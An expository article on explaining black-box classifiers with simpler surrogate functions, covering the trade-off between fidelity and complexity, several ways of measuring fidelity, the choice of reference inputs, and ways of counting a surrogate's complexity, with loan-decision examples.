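# Understandability and fidelity when one simple function explains a black-box classifier

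## Explaining a classifier by a simpler function

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of several classes. A bank might use one to sort loan applications into "approve" and "decline" based on the applicant's monthly income and monthly debt repayments. Most classifiers first compute a real-valued score f(x) for an input x, then turn that score into a class. The function f is called the decision function. The bank's classifier might approve an application when f(x) is above zero and decline it otherwise.

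If the score is income minus three times repayments minus $1,000, a loan officer can recompute any decision by hand and object that the weight of three is too harsh. Many trained classifiers can't be checked this way. The score may depend on thousands of fitted numbers, or the company that sells the classifier may keep its formula secret. Either way, the classifier is a black box, meaning that people can observe its outputs but can't follow how it produces them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term for both cases.

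A surrogate is a simpler function, written g, built to imitate the classifier in a form people can inspect. For the loan classifier, g might be the rule "decline if repayments exceed a quarter of income". Anybody can read that rule, but it will approve some applicants whom the classifier declines. The main question about surrogates is how much of this disagreement one has to accept to get a readable function.

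### The objective and the trade-off curve

The usual way to make the question precise is as a minimisation:

choose g from G to minimise L(f, g) + λ·Ω(g).

G, the class of permitted surrogates, fixes their functional form, such as weighted sums of the inputs or decision trees, which are flowcharts of tests that end in a class. L(f, g) measures how far the surrogate's outputs depart from the classifier's on a stated set of inputs. The simplest choice is the share of inputs that the two assign to different classes. Ω(g) measures complexity, for example the number of tests in a tree or of non-zero weights in a sum. The user sets λ, which is zero or positive, to weigh complexity against disagreement. At λ = 0.02, adding a test to a tree is worthwhile only if it removes at least two percentage points of disagreement.

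*Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) writes the design goal for surrogates in this form and applies the faithfulness term to a "use set", the inputs on which the surrogate has to be faithful. The objective behind LIME, a widely used method that fits a small weighted sum around one input, has no λ. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) adds L and Ω directly, which amounts to including λ in Ω.

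Five invented surrogates for the loan classifier show what λ does. The last four columns give the total L + λ·Ω.

| Surrogate | Ω (tests) | L | λ = 0 | λ = 0.02 | λ = 0.15 | λ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | **0.40** |
| One-test tree | 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 | **0.33** | 0.48 |
| Two-test tree | 2 | 0.08 | 0.08 | **0.12** | 0.38 | 0.68 |
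| Five-test tree | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 1.56 |
| Ten-test tree | 10 | 0.01 | **0.01** | 0.21 | 1.51 | 3.01 |

At λ = 0 there is no penalty for complexity, so the ten-test tree is selected. If G contained the classifier itself, the classifier would be selected with L = 0, but it would explain nothing. As λ grows, the selected tree shrinks to two tests and then to one. From λ = 0.22 upwards, the selected function is "approve everyone", which everybody can understand but which carries almost no information about the classifier.

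The trade-off curve does not need λ. For each level of complexity, it plots the lowest disagreement that any surrogate in G can attain with at most that much complexity. In the loan example, the curve starts at 0.40, drops to 0.08 at two tests, and then falls slowly to 0.01 at ten. It can never rise as complexity increases, because a higher complexity limit still allows the smaller trees. In *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) use Pareto optimality to define which surrogates are worth having. One surrogate Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and strictly better on at least one, and a surrogate is Pareto-optimal if nothing in the class dominates it.

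A curve from an actual black box comes from Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*. Their black box was a monitor for a taxiing airplane. From the time of day, the clouds and the plane's starting position, it predicts whether the camera system that locates the runway's centreline will work properly. The monitor was itself a decision tree, but one with more than 800 nodes. Among the Pareto-optimal surrogates, all of them small flowcharts, three had these scores:

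- agreement with the monitor 0.61, explainability 0.95
- agreement 0.90, explainability 0.89
- agreement 0.94, explainability 0.71

The explainability score rewards unused nodes and tests that the user prefers, so its absolute values mean little. Still, lowering agreement from 0.94 to 0.90 allows a much simpler flowchart. The flowchart with 0.90 agreement can be stated in one sentence: the camera can be trusted in the morning if the plane starts within 2.5 metres of the centreline, and at any hour if it starts within 0.5 metres.

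A well-chosen λ cannot always replace the whole curve. Torfah and colleagues object that, in general, any single combined score leaves out some Pareto-optimal surrogates, and the loan table contains an example. No candidate dominates the five-test tree, but the ten-test tree has a lower total when λ is below 0.01, and the two-test tree does when λ is above about 0.007. Every λ falls in at least one of these ranges, so none selects the five-test tree, even if the loan officer would have liked it best. Torfah and colleagues also object that one would have to try infinitely many weights. This objection is weaker, because with finitely many candidates the winner changes at only finitely many values of λ (three in the table).

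The drawback of the curve is that it can take a long time to compute. Joshi and colleagues gave the exact method of Torfah's group 20 minutes per problem and allowed only trees with fewer than six tests. The method traced the full curve for the airplane monitor and for a small neural network with four inputs, but found no points for networks with six and eight inputs. The faster search developed by Joshi's group found at least four trees for each of those two larger networks. For two of the trees for each network, the group could prove that no slightly better tree existed nearby, which is a much weaker result than proving the trees optimal.

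The choice of G can also matter more than any choice of λ. Torfah and colleagues trained a neural network on 100,000 synthetic loan records in which most applicants under 30 were denied credit, as were most of those between 30 and 49 who earned less than $6,000 a month. The surrogates they fitted could split age only at 35 and at 60. A flowchart made of such tests, however many nodes it has, cannot separate a 29-year-old from an otherwise identical 32-year-old. So if the network learned the pattern in its training data, the curve for this G flattens out above zero.

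### Fidelity is not accuracy

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the classifier's on a stated set of inputs. Accuracy is how often a classifier or a surrogate matches the true labels. The formula can be the same for both. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) compute fidelity as an accuracy score, with the black box's predictions in place of the true labels. But the two scores can easily differ. Suppose the bank later learns how 100 applicants would have turned out.

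| Classifier | Surrogate | Surrogate against the truth | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agrees | Right | 78 |
| Right | Disagrees | Wrong | 7 |
| Wrong | Agrees | Wrong | 12 |
| Wrong | Disagrees | Right | 3 |

The classifier's accuracy is 85%, the surrogate's fidelity is 90% and the surrogate's accuracy is 81%. The twelve applicants in the third row count against the surrogate's accuracy but in favour of its fidelity. They should count towards fidelity, because anyone who wants to find the classifier's mistakes needs a surrogate that reproduces them. The three in the last row count the other way, because the surrogate is correct but fails to describe what the classifier does. The two accuracies can never differ by more than the rate of disagreement, here 10 points, so a surrogate with high fidelity must have accuracy close to the classifier's, whether the classifier is good or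 poor.

*Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (White, 2026) gives an example of this. One of its classifiers, a logistic regression, assigns several functional labels at once to yeast genes. Its F1 against the true labels is only 0.63 (F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the classifier finds). A linear surrogate, scored against the classifier's own predictions, has a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.93, for an F1 of about 0.90. White fitted and scored the surrogate on the same genes, so its fidelity on new genes is probably lower. The surrogate's agreement with the classifier is expected because both functions are linear, and the surrogate reproduces the classifier's errors as well as its correct labels.

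How one trains g depends on which of the two quantities one wants. According to *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020), fidelity can improve substantially when the surrogate learns from the black box's predicted labels instead of the true ones. The paper also mentions a different use of the technique, in which the black box serves as a teacher to make a small tree or rule set more accurate.

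Even very high fidelity does not establish which inputs the classifier uses. Rudin's example is models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal history and do not explicitly use race. But race correlates with both in the data Rudin has worked with, so a surrogate that uses race could match the predictions fairly well while misdescribing how the model computes them. Rudin thinks this happened to the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model containing race to COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. The conclusion may be true, but the fit could not establish it, because L compares only outputs, and two functions can compute nearly the same outputs in different ways.

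### Global surrogates, local surrogates and models that are simple from the start

Guidotti and colleagues formally define the black box model explanation problem as finding a procedure that takes a black box f and a dataset D = {X, Y} of inputs and labels, and returns a comprehensible global predictor g. The predictor must be able to mimic f, and there must exist an "explanator" function ε that derives from g a set of explanations E that people can understand, so that ε(g) = E. If g is a decision tree, E might be a drawing of the tree or the list of rules read off its branches.

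Their black box outcome explanation problem is less demanding. In it, g is a local predictor, and ε takes f, g and one input x and returns an explanation for that input alone. A global surrogate should hold over the whole input space, while a local surrogate should hold only near one input. The global surrogate for the loan classifier describes the bank's policy. A local one might show that repayments weigh twice as heavily as income for one applicant, but be quite wrong about an applicant with three times the salary.

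Neither definition quantifies "comprehensible" or "mimic"; Ω and L do. Moving from a global to a local explanation means changing L. Ribeiro and colleagues write it as L(f, g, π), where π gives each input a weight that falls with distance from the input being explained, so distant disagreements hardly count. They point out that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, since a feature that matters overall may not matter locally, and vice versa. They also say that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, but this is true only if the surrogate agrees with the classifier on every input. A surrogate that matches the classifier on 95% of applicants can be wrong about everyone in a small group of similar applicants, which may include the person who wants an explanation.

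Another option is to skip the surrogate and learn an understandable predictor directly from the dataset D, which Guidotti and colleagues call the transparent box design problem. This involves no black box f, so there is nothing for the predictor to be faithful to. Rudin argues that this is the better course for high-stakes decisions, and that simple models often predict as well as complex ones on tables of meaningful features, contrary to the common objection. For example, a three-rule model that uses only age and number of past crimes predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS. In a project on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms that Rudin's group compared on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%.

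Rudin's evidence is about the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity when one is free to choose the model, whereas the curve described above shows the trade-off between fidelity and simplicity when f is already fixed. This curve can be steep even where a simple model is as accurate as f, because the two can disagree on individual cases. An auditor who has to examine the classifier that a bank actually runs cannot replace it with a simpler one, so the fidelity curve is the one that matters for the audit.

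Rudin argues more generally that surrogates "must be wrong", because a completely faithful one would equal the original model and make the original unnecessary. Rudin adds that a surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, without the user knowing when. The second point is serious, but the first is too strong. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, distinguishes agreement on a finite set of points from exact equality on every input. It cites a result by Vidal and Schiffer that any random forest or boosted ensemble (classifiers that combine the outputs of many trees) computes exactly the same function as some single decision tree. Perfect fidelity is therefore possible, but the single tree may be too large to read. The defensible version of Rudin's claim is that a readable surrogate must be wrong somewhere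 whenever the classifier has no readable equivalent.

### Kernels and support vector machines

Support vector machines are a useful test case because their whole decision function can be written on one line but is usually still unreadable. *Support Vector Machines with Applications* (Moguerza and Muñoz, 2006) starts from the geometry. Suppose past borrowers are plotted as points, with income on one axis and repayments on the other, and a straight line separates those who repaid from those who defaulted. Usually many lines would do this, and the support vector machine uses the one furthest from both groups. If the line is written as wᵀx + b = 0, with w and b scaled so that the nearest borrowers on either side score exactly +1 and −1, then the gap between the groups is 2/‖w‖, and the widest gap has the smallest ‖w‖. The borrowers on the edge of the gap are the support vectors. The line depends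 only on them, so deleting any other borrower from the records would not move it.

Real groups overlap, so in practice the machine minimises a sum of two terms,

(1/n) Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)) + μ‖w‖²,

where n is the number of borrowers and yᵢ is +1 for a borrower who repaid and −1 for one who defaulted. The first term penalises borrowers on the wrong side of the line or inside the gap, and these become support vectors too. The expression looks like L + λ·Ω, but the resemblance is superficial. Its first term measures fit to the true labels, and its second restrains the size of w without making the function any shorter to write down.

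A straight line is often too crude a boundary. We can instead map each input x to a point Φ(x) in a space with more coordinates, called the feature space, and draw a flat boundary there. For an x with two inputs, Φ(x) might have the six coordinates 1, √2·x₁, √2·x₂, x₁², x₂² and √2·x₁x₂. A flat boundary in this feature space corresponds to a curve in the original two coordinates. A kernel is a function k(x, z) that equals the inner product Φ(x)ᵀΦ(z), and it lets us find that product without computing the feature-space coordinates. In this example, the kernel is (1 + xᵀz)². For x = (1, 2) and z = (3, 1), xᵀz is 5, so the kernel gives 6² = 36. Computing the inner product from the six coordinates gives 1 + 6 + 4 + 9 + 4 + 12, which is also 36.

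The vector w that solves the training problem is always a weighted sum of the training points' images, w = Σ αᵢ Φ(xᵢ). Substituting this into f(x) = wᵀΦ(x) + b gives the decision function

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b.

The weight αᵢ is zero for every training point that is not a support vector. Among the support vectors, it is positive for applicants who repaid and negative for those who defaulted, so the score is a weighted sum of the new applicant's similarities to the support vectors.

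The kernel determines how readable the sum is. With the linear kernel k(x, z) = xᵀz, the sum reduces to one weight for income, one for repayments and the constant b, however many support vectors there are. The sum can't be reduced this way with the Gaussian kernel, k(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖²/c), because its feature space has infinitely many coordinates. This kernel measures similarity. It equals 1 when x and z coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the constant c. If money is measured in thousands of dollars and c = 2, an applicant with income 4 and repayments 1 has similarity 0.61 to a past borrower at (5, 1) and less than a millionth to one at (9, 3). Each support vector therefore raises or lowers the score mainly for applicants close to it, and an applicant's score is the sum of these effects and b.

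Moguerza and Muñoz note that support vectors are usually a small fraction of the sample, which keeps the computation fast. This helps a reader much less. If 2% of 20,000 past borrowers are support vectors, the function has 400 terms. Each term makes sense alone ("resembles borrower 1,173, who defaulted"), but to find out whether another $500 of income would change the decision, a reader has to recompute all 400, because the change alters the applicant's distance from every support vector. Ribeiro and colleagues say the same of weighted sums of input features. When hundreds or thousands of terms contribute to a prediction, they argue, nobody can be expected to see why the model made it, even if every weight is shown.

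They also trained a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. A local surrogate for one post gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned an artefact of message headers, which could not be seen from its accuracy.

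That discovery came from an explanation of one post, and a reader might have to look at many posts before finding a revealing one. This is why a single function for the whole classifier is attractive. A bank can print it in a policy document. An auditor can check it against any applicant, including kinds that have never applied, and can argue with the bank about the policy as a whole. With separate explanations, they would have to argue about one customer at a time.

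## Measuring fidelity to the classifier

A bank that prints one function in a policy document should also state how closely that function matches the classifier. Several formulas measure this, and they can rank the same two surrogates differently.

### Labels, scores and probabilities

Label agreement is the share of reference inputs x₁, …, xₙ to which the classifier and the surrogate assign the same class:

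agreement = (1/n) Σ 1[class of f at xᵢ = class of g at xᵢ],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) uses this formula to score a three-level decision tree. Agreement ignores how confident the classifier is. As Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, points out, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 turn into the same label.

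Mean squared error compares the numbers behind the labels, which may be raw scores or probabilities:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))².

For probabilities, Burger gives this a useful reading. Suppose outcomes really did occur with the classifier's probabilities, and we scored each forecast by its squared distance from the outcome (1 or 0). The surrogate's expected penalty would then exceed the classifier's by exactly (f − g)². For raw scores the size of the MSE depends on the units, so people often divide by the variance of the classifier's scores:

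R² = 1 − MSE / Var(f).

R² is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a constant equal to the average score. Neither measure depends on the decision threshold. R² rises when the reference inputs are more varied, even if the typical error stays the same, because Var(f) grows.

The squared Hellinger distance compares two sets of class probabilities, p from the classifier and q from the surrogate:

H² = ½ Σ (√p_c − √q_c)², summed over the classes c and then averaged over inputs.

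It runs from 0 to 1, and Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, use it as their loss for classification. It is stricter than squared error about rare events. Moving a probability from 0.5 to 0.6 and moving one from 0.001 to 0.101 both give a squared error of 0.01, but H² is 0.005 in the first case and 0.042 in the second. It ignores the threshold too, and it needs probabilities. A support vector machine outputs only a score, so somebody has to fit a conversion first, and the distance then depends on that conversion. (For kernel classifiers one can also measure the distance between two decision functions in feature space.)

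Here are four invented applicants, with the approval probabilities that the classifier and two surrogates give them.

| | Applicant 1 | Applicant 2 | Applicant 3 | Applicant 4 | Agreement | MSE | R² | H² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 | | | | |
| Surrogate A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | **100%** | 0.063 | 0.39 | 0.052 |
| Surrogate B | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 50% | **0.005** | **0.95** | **0.003** |

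If the bank approves everyone with a probability above 0.5, A gets every decision right and B gets half of them wrong. If the bank instead uses the probability to set an interest rate, B is much better.

Correlations leave out even more. *Petal-X* (2024) evaluates a linear surrogate for a model of cardiovascular risk by Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order in which the two functions rank patients. A surrogate that halved every patient's risk would score 1, which seems a serious omission when the risk estimate is meant for the patient.

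A high R² can also make a surrogate seem closer to the classifier than it is. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had the language model GPT-6 Astra write surrogates for 32 models that predict how stroke patients fare. They compared each surrogate's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), with those of the original model on patients who joined the trial after the training period. For the neural networks, the mean R² was 0.941 and the mean absolute difference was 0.269. An error of that size turns a risk of 50% into 57%, or 2% into 2.6%, which a doctor could not work out from the R² alone.

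### The choice of reference inputs

All of these formulas average over a set of inputs, so a fidelity score without that set is incomplete. Suppose a simpler loan classifier approves everyone with a monthly income above $4,000. Among real applicants, 40% earn less than that, 15% earn between $4,000 and $5,000, and 2% earn more than $12,000. Consider three surrogates:

- the band: approve incomes from $4,000 to $12,000
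- the high bar: approve incomes above $5,000
- the lookup table: repeat the classifier's answer for every application in the training data, and approve everyone else

| Reference inputs | Band | High bar | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training applications | 98% | 85% | **100%** |
| New applications | **98%** | 85% | 60% |
| Perturbed copies of one applicant, $3,500 to $5,500 | **100%** | 50% | 75% |
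| Uniform grid, $0 to $20,000 | 60% | **95%** | 80% |

The four rows give four different rankings. Measuring fidelity on the training data favours memorisation. The grid gives 40% of its weight to incomes above $12,000, which hardly any applicants have.

An experiment by Seppäläinen and colleagues on Adult, a dataset of census records, showed a reversal of this kind. They compared one linear model for the whole input space with a large collection of local models, each fitted around one training record. The collection matched the neural network better on the training records, but the single linear model matched it better on new records, for which the collection used the local model of the nearest training record. Such reversals don't always occur. When Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) reconstructed tree-based models from queries in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, fidelity on a uniform sample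 often agreed with fidelity on test data.

Researchers usually measure a local surrogate's fidelity on perturbed inputs. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), for instance, computes the root mean squared error over 50,000 synthetic points within a fixed radius of the input. If the neighbourhood is large, the average error can hide poor fidelity near its centre. Burger trained a small neural network on a two-dimensional problem, picked 50 points near its decision boundary and fitted a logistic surrogate around each. The mean squared difference between the network's and the surrogate's probabilities was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 within 0.3 units of the point being explained. Only 4.3% of the perturbed points fell that close, so they barely affected the overall average.

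Perturbation can also produce inputs that can't exist. When Burger added Gaussian noise to five numerical features of the Adult dataset, 73% of the resulting records were physically impossible, usually because capital gains or losses had become negative. Most people have zero of both, and for them symmetric noise makes at least one negative three times out of four. A surrogate's score on such records measures how well it matches the classifier on inputs that will never occur in practice.

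The right inputs for measuring fidelity depend on the claim. New applications are suitable for describing how the bank treats its applicants. Finding out whether applicants could game the classifier also requires unusual but possible inputs, and a grid of inputs may work better.

### Unbalanced classes

Suppose a fraud classifier says "no" on 95% of inputs. A surrogate that always says "no" agrees with it 95% of the time and explains nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two functions would reach by chance:

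κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement. The chance agreement p_e is the sum, over all classes, of the share of inputs that the classifier puts in the class times the share that the surrogate puts in it. *Comparison of symbolic regression algorithms in Star/galaxy/quasar separation* (2026) computes p_e this way to compare predicted classes of astronomical objects with the true ones. For the constant surrogate, p_e = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, which equals p_o, so kappa is zero.

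Now take a surrogate that, out of 100 inputs, finds three of the five "yes" cases and wrongly labels two "no" cases "yes". Its agreement is 96%, one point higher, and its kappa is (0.96 − 0.905)/0.095 = 0.58.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) gives real figures of this kind for two automatic classifiers that judged whether language models' written reasoning was faithful. On one group of 3,232 cases, the classifiers agreed 82.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.35. On another group, agreement was slightly lower, at 80.8%, but kappa was higher, at 0.42.

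Kappa still depends on the balance of the classes, as *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) shows. If a surrogate reproduces 90% of the classifier's "yes" answers and 90% of its "no" answers, its kappa is 0.80 when half the classifier's answers are "yes", 0.43 when 5% are, and 0.14 when 1% are. The simplest remedy is to report the agreement separately for each class. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists per-class fidelity as the measure for unbalanced data. The average of the per-class figures is the balanced fidelity, which is 50% for any constant surrogate when there are two classes.

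Even a balanced score can overstate fidelity if one class is full of easy cases. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) built surrogates that imitate an image classifier's yes-or-no decision about a single class, such as "school bus". Balanced fidelity averaged about 99% over three classes. But most of the "no" images were random pictures that look nothing like a bus. When the "no" images came only from the five classes nearest to the target in the classifier's final layer, fidelity fell to 85% for school buses and 67% for beagles.

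R² compares a surrogate's error with that of a constant, the average score. Burger generalises this to any reference predictor r with Target-Model Skill, defined as 1 − MSE(g)/MSE(r), where g is the surrogate. In the neural-network experiment, with a constant as the reference, Target-Model Skill averaged 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.26 close to the point being explained, so the surrogates were only modestly better than a constant near the decision boundary.

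### Matching outputs for different reasons

A surrogate can pass every test described so far and still rely on a feature the classifier ignores. Let x₁ and x₂ be an applicant's income and rent, measured as differences from their averages, and suppose they are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ. The classifier f = sign(x₁) uses only income, and the surrogate g = sign(x₂) uses only rent.

Their agreement has an exact formula. Rescaling doesn't change signs, so give both variables variance 1 and write x₂ = ρx₁ + √(1 − ρ²)·z, where z is a standard Gaussian independent of x₁. In the plane with axes x₁ and z, all directions are equally likely. The boundary of f is the line where x₁ = 0, the boundary of g is the line where x₂ = 0, and the angle between the two lines is arccos(ρ). The functions disagree in the two opposite wedges between the lines, which cover 2·arccos(ρ) out of the full 2π. Therefore

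agreement = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π.

The surrogate agrees with the classifier on 89.9% of applicants when ρ = 0.95 and on 95.5% when ρ = 0.99. Because the classes are perfectly balanced, kappa is still 0.80 and 0.91 after correcting for chance. Yet the surrogate uses the wrong feature to explain every decision, including those it predicts correctly. It would mislead an applicant who moves to a cheaper flat about how the move affects the decision.

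Rudin's criticism of the COMPAS analysis is a specific case of this problem. To show that the surrogate uses a different feature from the classifier, an auditor has to test inputs that break the correlation. If income and rent vary independently, agreement between the surrogate and the classifier drops to 50%, but the inputs that cause this drop rarely occur in practice. With two features correlated at 0.95, Burger found that independent noise on the scale of the features put 67% of the perturbed points in regions of low density, compared with about 10% of real points. An auditor therefore has to accept some unusual inputs to learn which feature the classifier uses.

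*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls agreement on outputs "external fidelity" and agreement in reasoning "internal fidelity". *Unifying VXAI* describes two tests of internal fidelity. One compares the features that matter most to each function, and the other compares counterfactuals, which are changed inputs that would reverse each function's decision. In the loan example, the classifier's counterfactuals change the income and the surrogate's change the rent, so either test would detect the mismatch.

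Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured both kinds of agreement between pairs of language models, with one model standing in for the other. They asked eleven models 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short texts and recorded the log-odds of the answer, then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. The median squared correlation between two models was 0.718 for the log-odds and 0.451 for the changes, so the models were more alike in their answers than in which sentences affected those answers. Part of this gap arises because two competent models both answer "yes" to the same questions, which raises the overall correlation of the log-odds. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, that squared correlation was 0.66 overall, but only 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups of questions that share a true answer. Among questions that both models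 answered correctly, the changes could even correlate more strongly than the log-odds.

### When a faithful surrogate misses what makes the model good

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) asks whether a faithful surrogate also captures why a complex model predicts well. Eshbaugh measures how linear a trained network f is with a score, λ(f), which is unrelated to the penalty weight λ. The score is the R², against the network's outputs, of the linear function (with a constant term) that comes closest to f in mean squared error. A score of 1 means that a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant reproduces the network perfectly.

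The experiments compare a network, its linear surrogate, and a baseline linear model trained directly on the true values. The results on the first two datasets were as follows.

| Dataset | Linearity score | Network, R² on truth | Baseline, R² on truth | Surrogate, R² on truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, y = x·sin(x) plus noise | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

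The synthetic case is a sanity check. The curve x·sin(x) is symmetric around zero, so the best straight line through it is flat and explains none of its variance. In the insurance case, the surrogate reproduces 92% of the variance in the network's outputs, but the other 8% contains everything that made the network better than a plain linear model.

The surrogate had to lose any gain that came from nonlinearity, because it is linear. It is more surprising that it did worse than the baseline, which is also linear. If both are least-squares fits on the same inputs, they can differ only by a linear trend in the network's errors, which the surrogate copies. To explain the drop from 0.78 to 0.67, that trend would have to make up most of the network's error, which would be odd for a well-trained network. Eshbaugh doesn't report the spread over repeated fits for this dataset, so the size of the drop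 may be specific to this network.

The third dataset is California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the network on the middle 80% of districts by income and tested it on that group and on the poorest and richest tenths. In the middle, the surrogate's typical error in predicting prices was 0.199 higher than the network's, but in the richest tenth it was 0.086 lower because the network was much worse there. Despite this change, fidelity was similar in the two groups, with a linearity score of about 0.65 in both. In the poorest tenth the score fell to 0.29, so fidelity again depended on the reference inputs.

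All three are regression problems, where the target is a number. The linearity score also works for a classifier's decision function, which is real-valued too, but a high score doesn't guarantee high label agreement, as surrogate B showed. The argument about lost gains applies to labels as well. Suppose the bank's classifier is 90% accurate and a simple rule trained on the true outcomes is 87% accurate. A surrogate with 95% fidelity could be anywhere from 85% to 95% accurate, so it may have lost the classifier's whole three-point advantage. Whenever the rate of disagreement is larger than the gap in accuracy between the complex model and a simple one, we can't tell from fidelity whether the surrogate contains what the complex model learned beyond the simple one. This matters to somebody hoping to learn from the classifier what makes borrowers default, though it may not matter to an auditor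 who only wants to know what the classifier does.

### What a fidelity report should state

According to *Petal-X*, a published checklist for medical AI studies already includes the fidelity of any surrogate. A percentage alone isn't enough to judge fidelity. For the two-test loan tree, a usable report might read: "The tree gave the same decision as the classifier on 92% of 1,000 new applications. Approving everyone would have matched it on 60%, and kappa is 0.83. Over 20 refits on different samples, agreement ranged from 89% to 93%. Of the 80 disagreements, 61 were applicants whose repayments were between 20% and 25% of income." This gives the measure, the inputs, the chance level, the spread and where most disagreements occur.

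The spread matters because many methods for fitting surrogates involve random sampling. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) reports medians over 20 random splits of the data. Variation in the explanation is also worth recording, since the explanation can change while the score barely changes. Burger fitted local linear surrogates to a random forest at 250 points. Redrawing the sample changed the most important feature in 8% of cases, and shuffling feature columns in the sample changed it in 16% to 20%. The mean squared difference from the forest stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066 throughout.

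Where f and g disagree is probably the easiest item to leave out, and it can be the most important. In eight of their stroke models, Liu and Yang planted a flaw that lowered the predicted log-odds by 1 for a subgroup of 6% to 13% of patients, which cuts the predicted odds of a bad outcome to about a third. To compare with the language model's surrogates, they also fitted a conventional surrogate with 42 terms, almost all for single features. It could not reproduce such a subgroup exactly, yet its R² was at least 0.904 on all 32 models. Listing the patients for whom f and g differ most, and checking what those patients have in common, is an easy way to look for a group like this.

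## Measuring how understandable an explanation is

A computer can measure fidelity by comparing the surrogate with the classifier. Understandability also depends on the reader, which makes the complexity term Ω harder to choose. Researchers either count the parts of a surrogate, which is fast enough to do for every candidate during fitting, or ask people to use it, which is slow but measures understandability more directly.

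### Counting the parts

Each functional form has its own counts.

| Functional form | Usual counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | non-zero weights | income − 3 × repayments has 2 |
| Decision tree | depth, nodes, leaves | two tests, one below the other, give depth 2, 5 nodes and 3 leaves |
| Rule set | rules, conditions per rule | the same tree gives 3 rules with 5 conditions in total |
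| Formula | operators, variables and constants | income − 3 × repayments has 5 |
| Kernel expansion | kernel terms | a machine with 400 support vectors has 400 |

Trees and rules are easy to compare because every leaf corresponds to exactly one rule, as *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) notes. In *CORTEX*, Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025) therefore convert their surrogate trees to rules, then compare methods by the number of rules and the average number of conditions. The other counts are cruder; a formula's count, for example, gives a sine the same weight as a plus sign.

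Counting non-zero weights ignores their size. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) also uses the entropy −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the absolute value of weight i divided by the sum of the absolute values. Four equal weights have an entropy of 1.39. If one of the four makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17.

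Description length, measured in bits, applies to any form. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes the principle: choose the model that minimises the bits needed to write down the model plus the bits needed to write down the data once the model is known. For a surrogate of a two-class classifier, the data are the classifier's answers, so the second part is a list of the inputs on which the two disagree. With n inputs and a share L of disagreements, the list takes about n·H(L) bits, where

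H(L) = −L log₂ L − (1 − L) log₂(1 − L).

Counting both size and disagreement in bits sets the trade-off between them without a λ, but not in a way that suits readers. Suppose each test in the loan trees takes 10 bits. On 50 applications, the two-test tree has the lowest total, at 40 bits. On 1,000 applications, the ten-test tree has the lowest total, at 181 bits against 422 for the two-test tree, because listing the disagreements now takes more bits. The extra applications haven't made the ten-test tree any easier to read. *On Cognitive Preferences* also borrows a joke about route directions that tell a driver to take every left turn except onto prime-numbered highways and streets named after presidents. Such directions could be very short and still nearly useless to the driver.

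Size also depends on what the reader wants explained. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) points out that explaining one decision of a tree takes at most as many tests as the tree is deep, while explaining the whole tree takes up to 2^d − 1 tests at depth d. At depth six, an applicant who wants one decision explained reads at most 6 tests, and an auditor who checks the whole tree reads up to 63. For a model that adds up one curve per feature, both explanations are the same size, because every decision uses all the curves.

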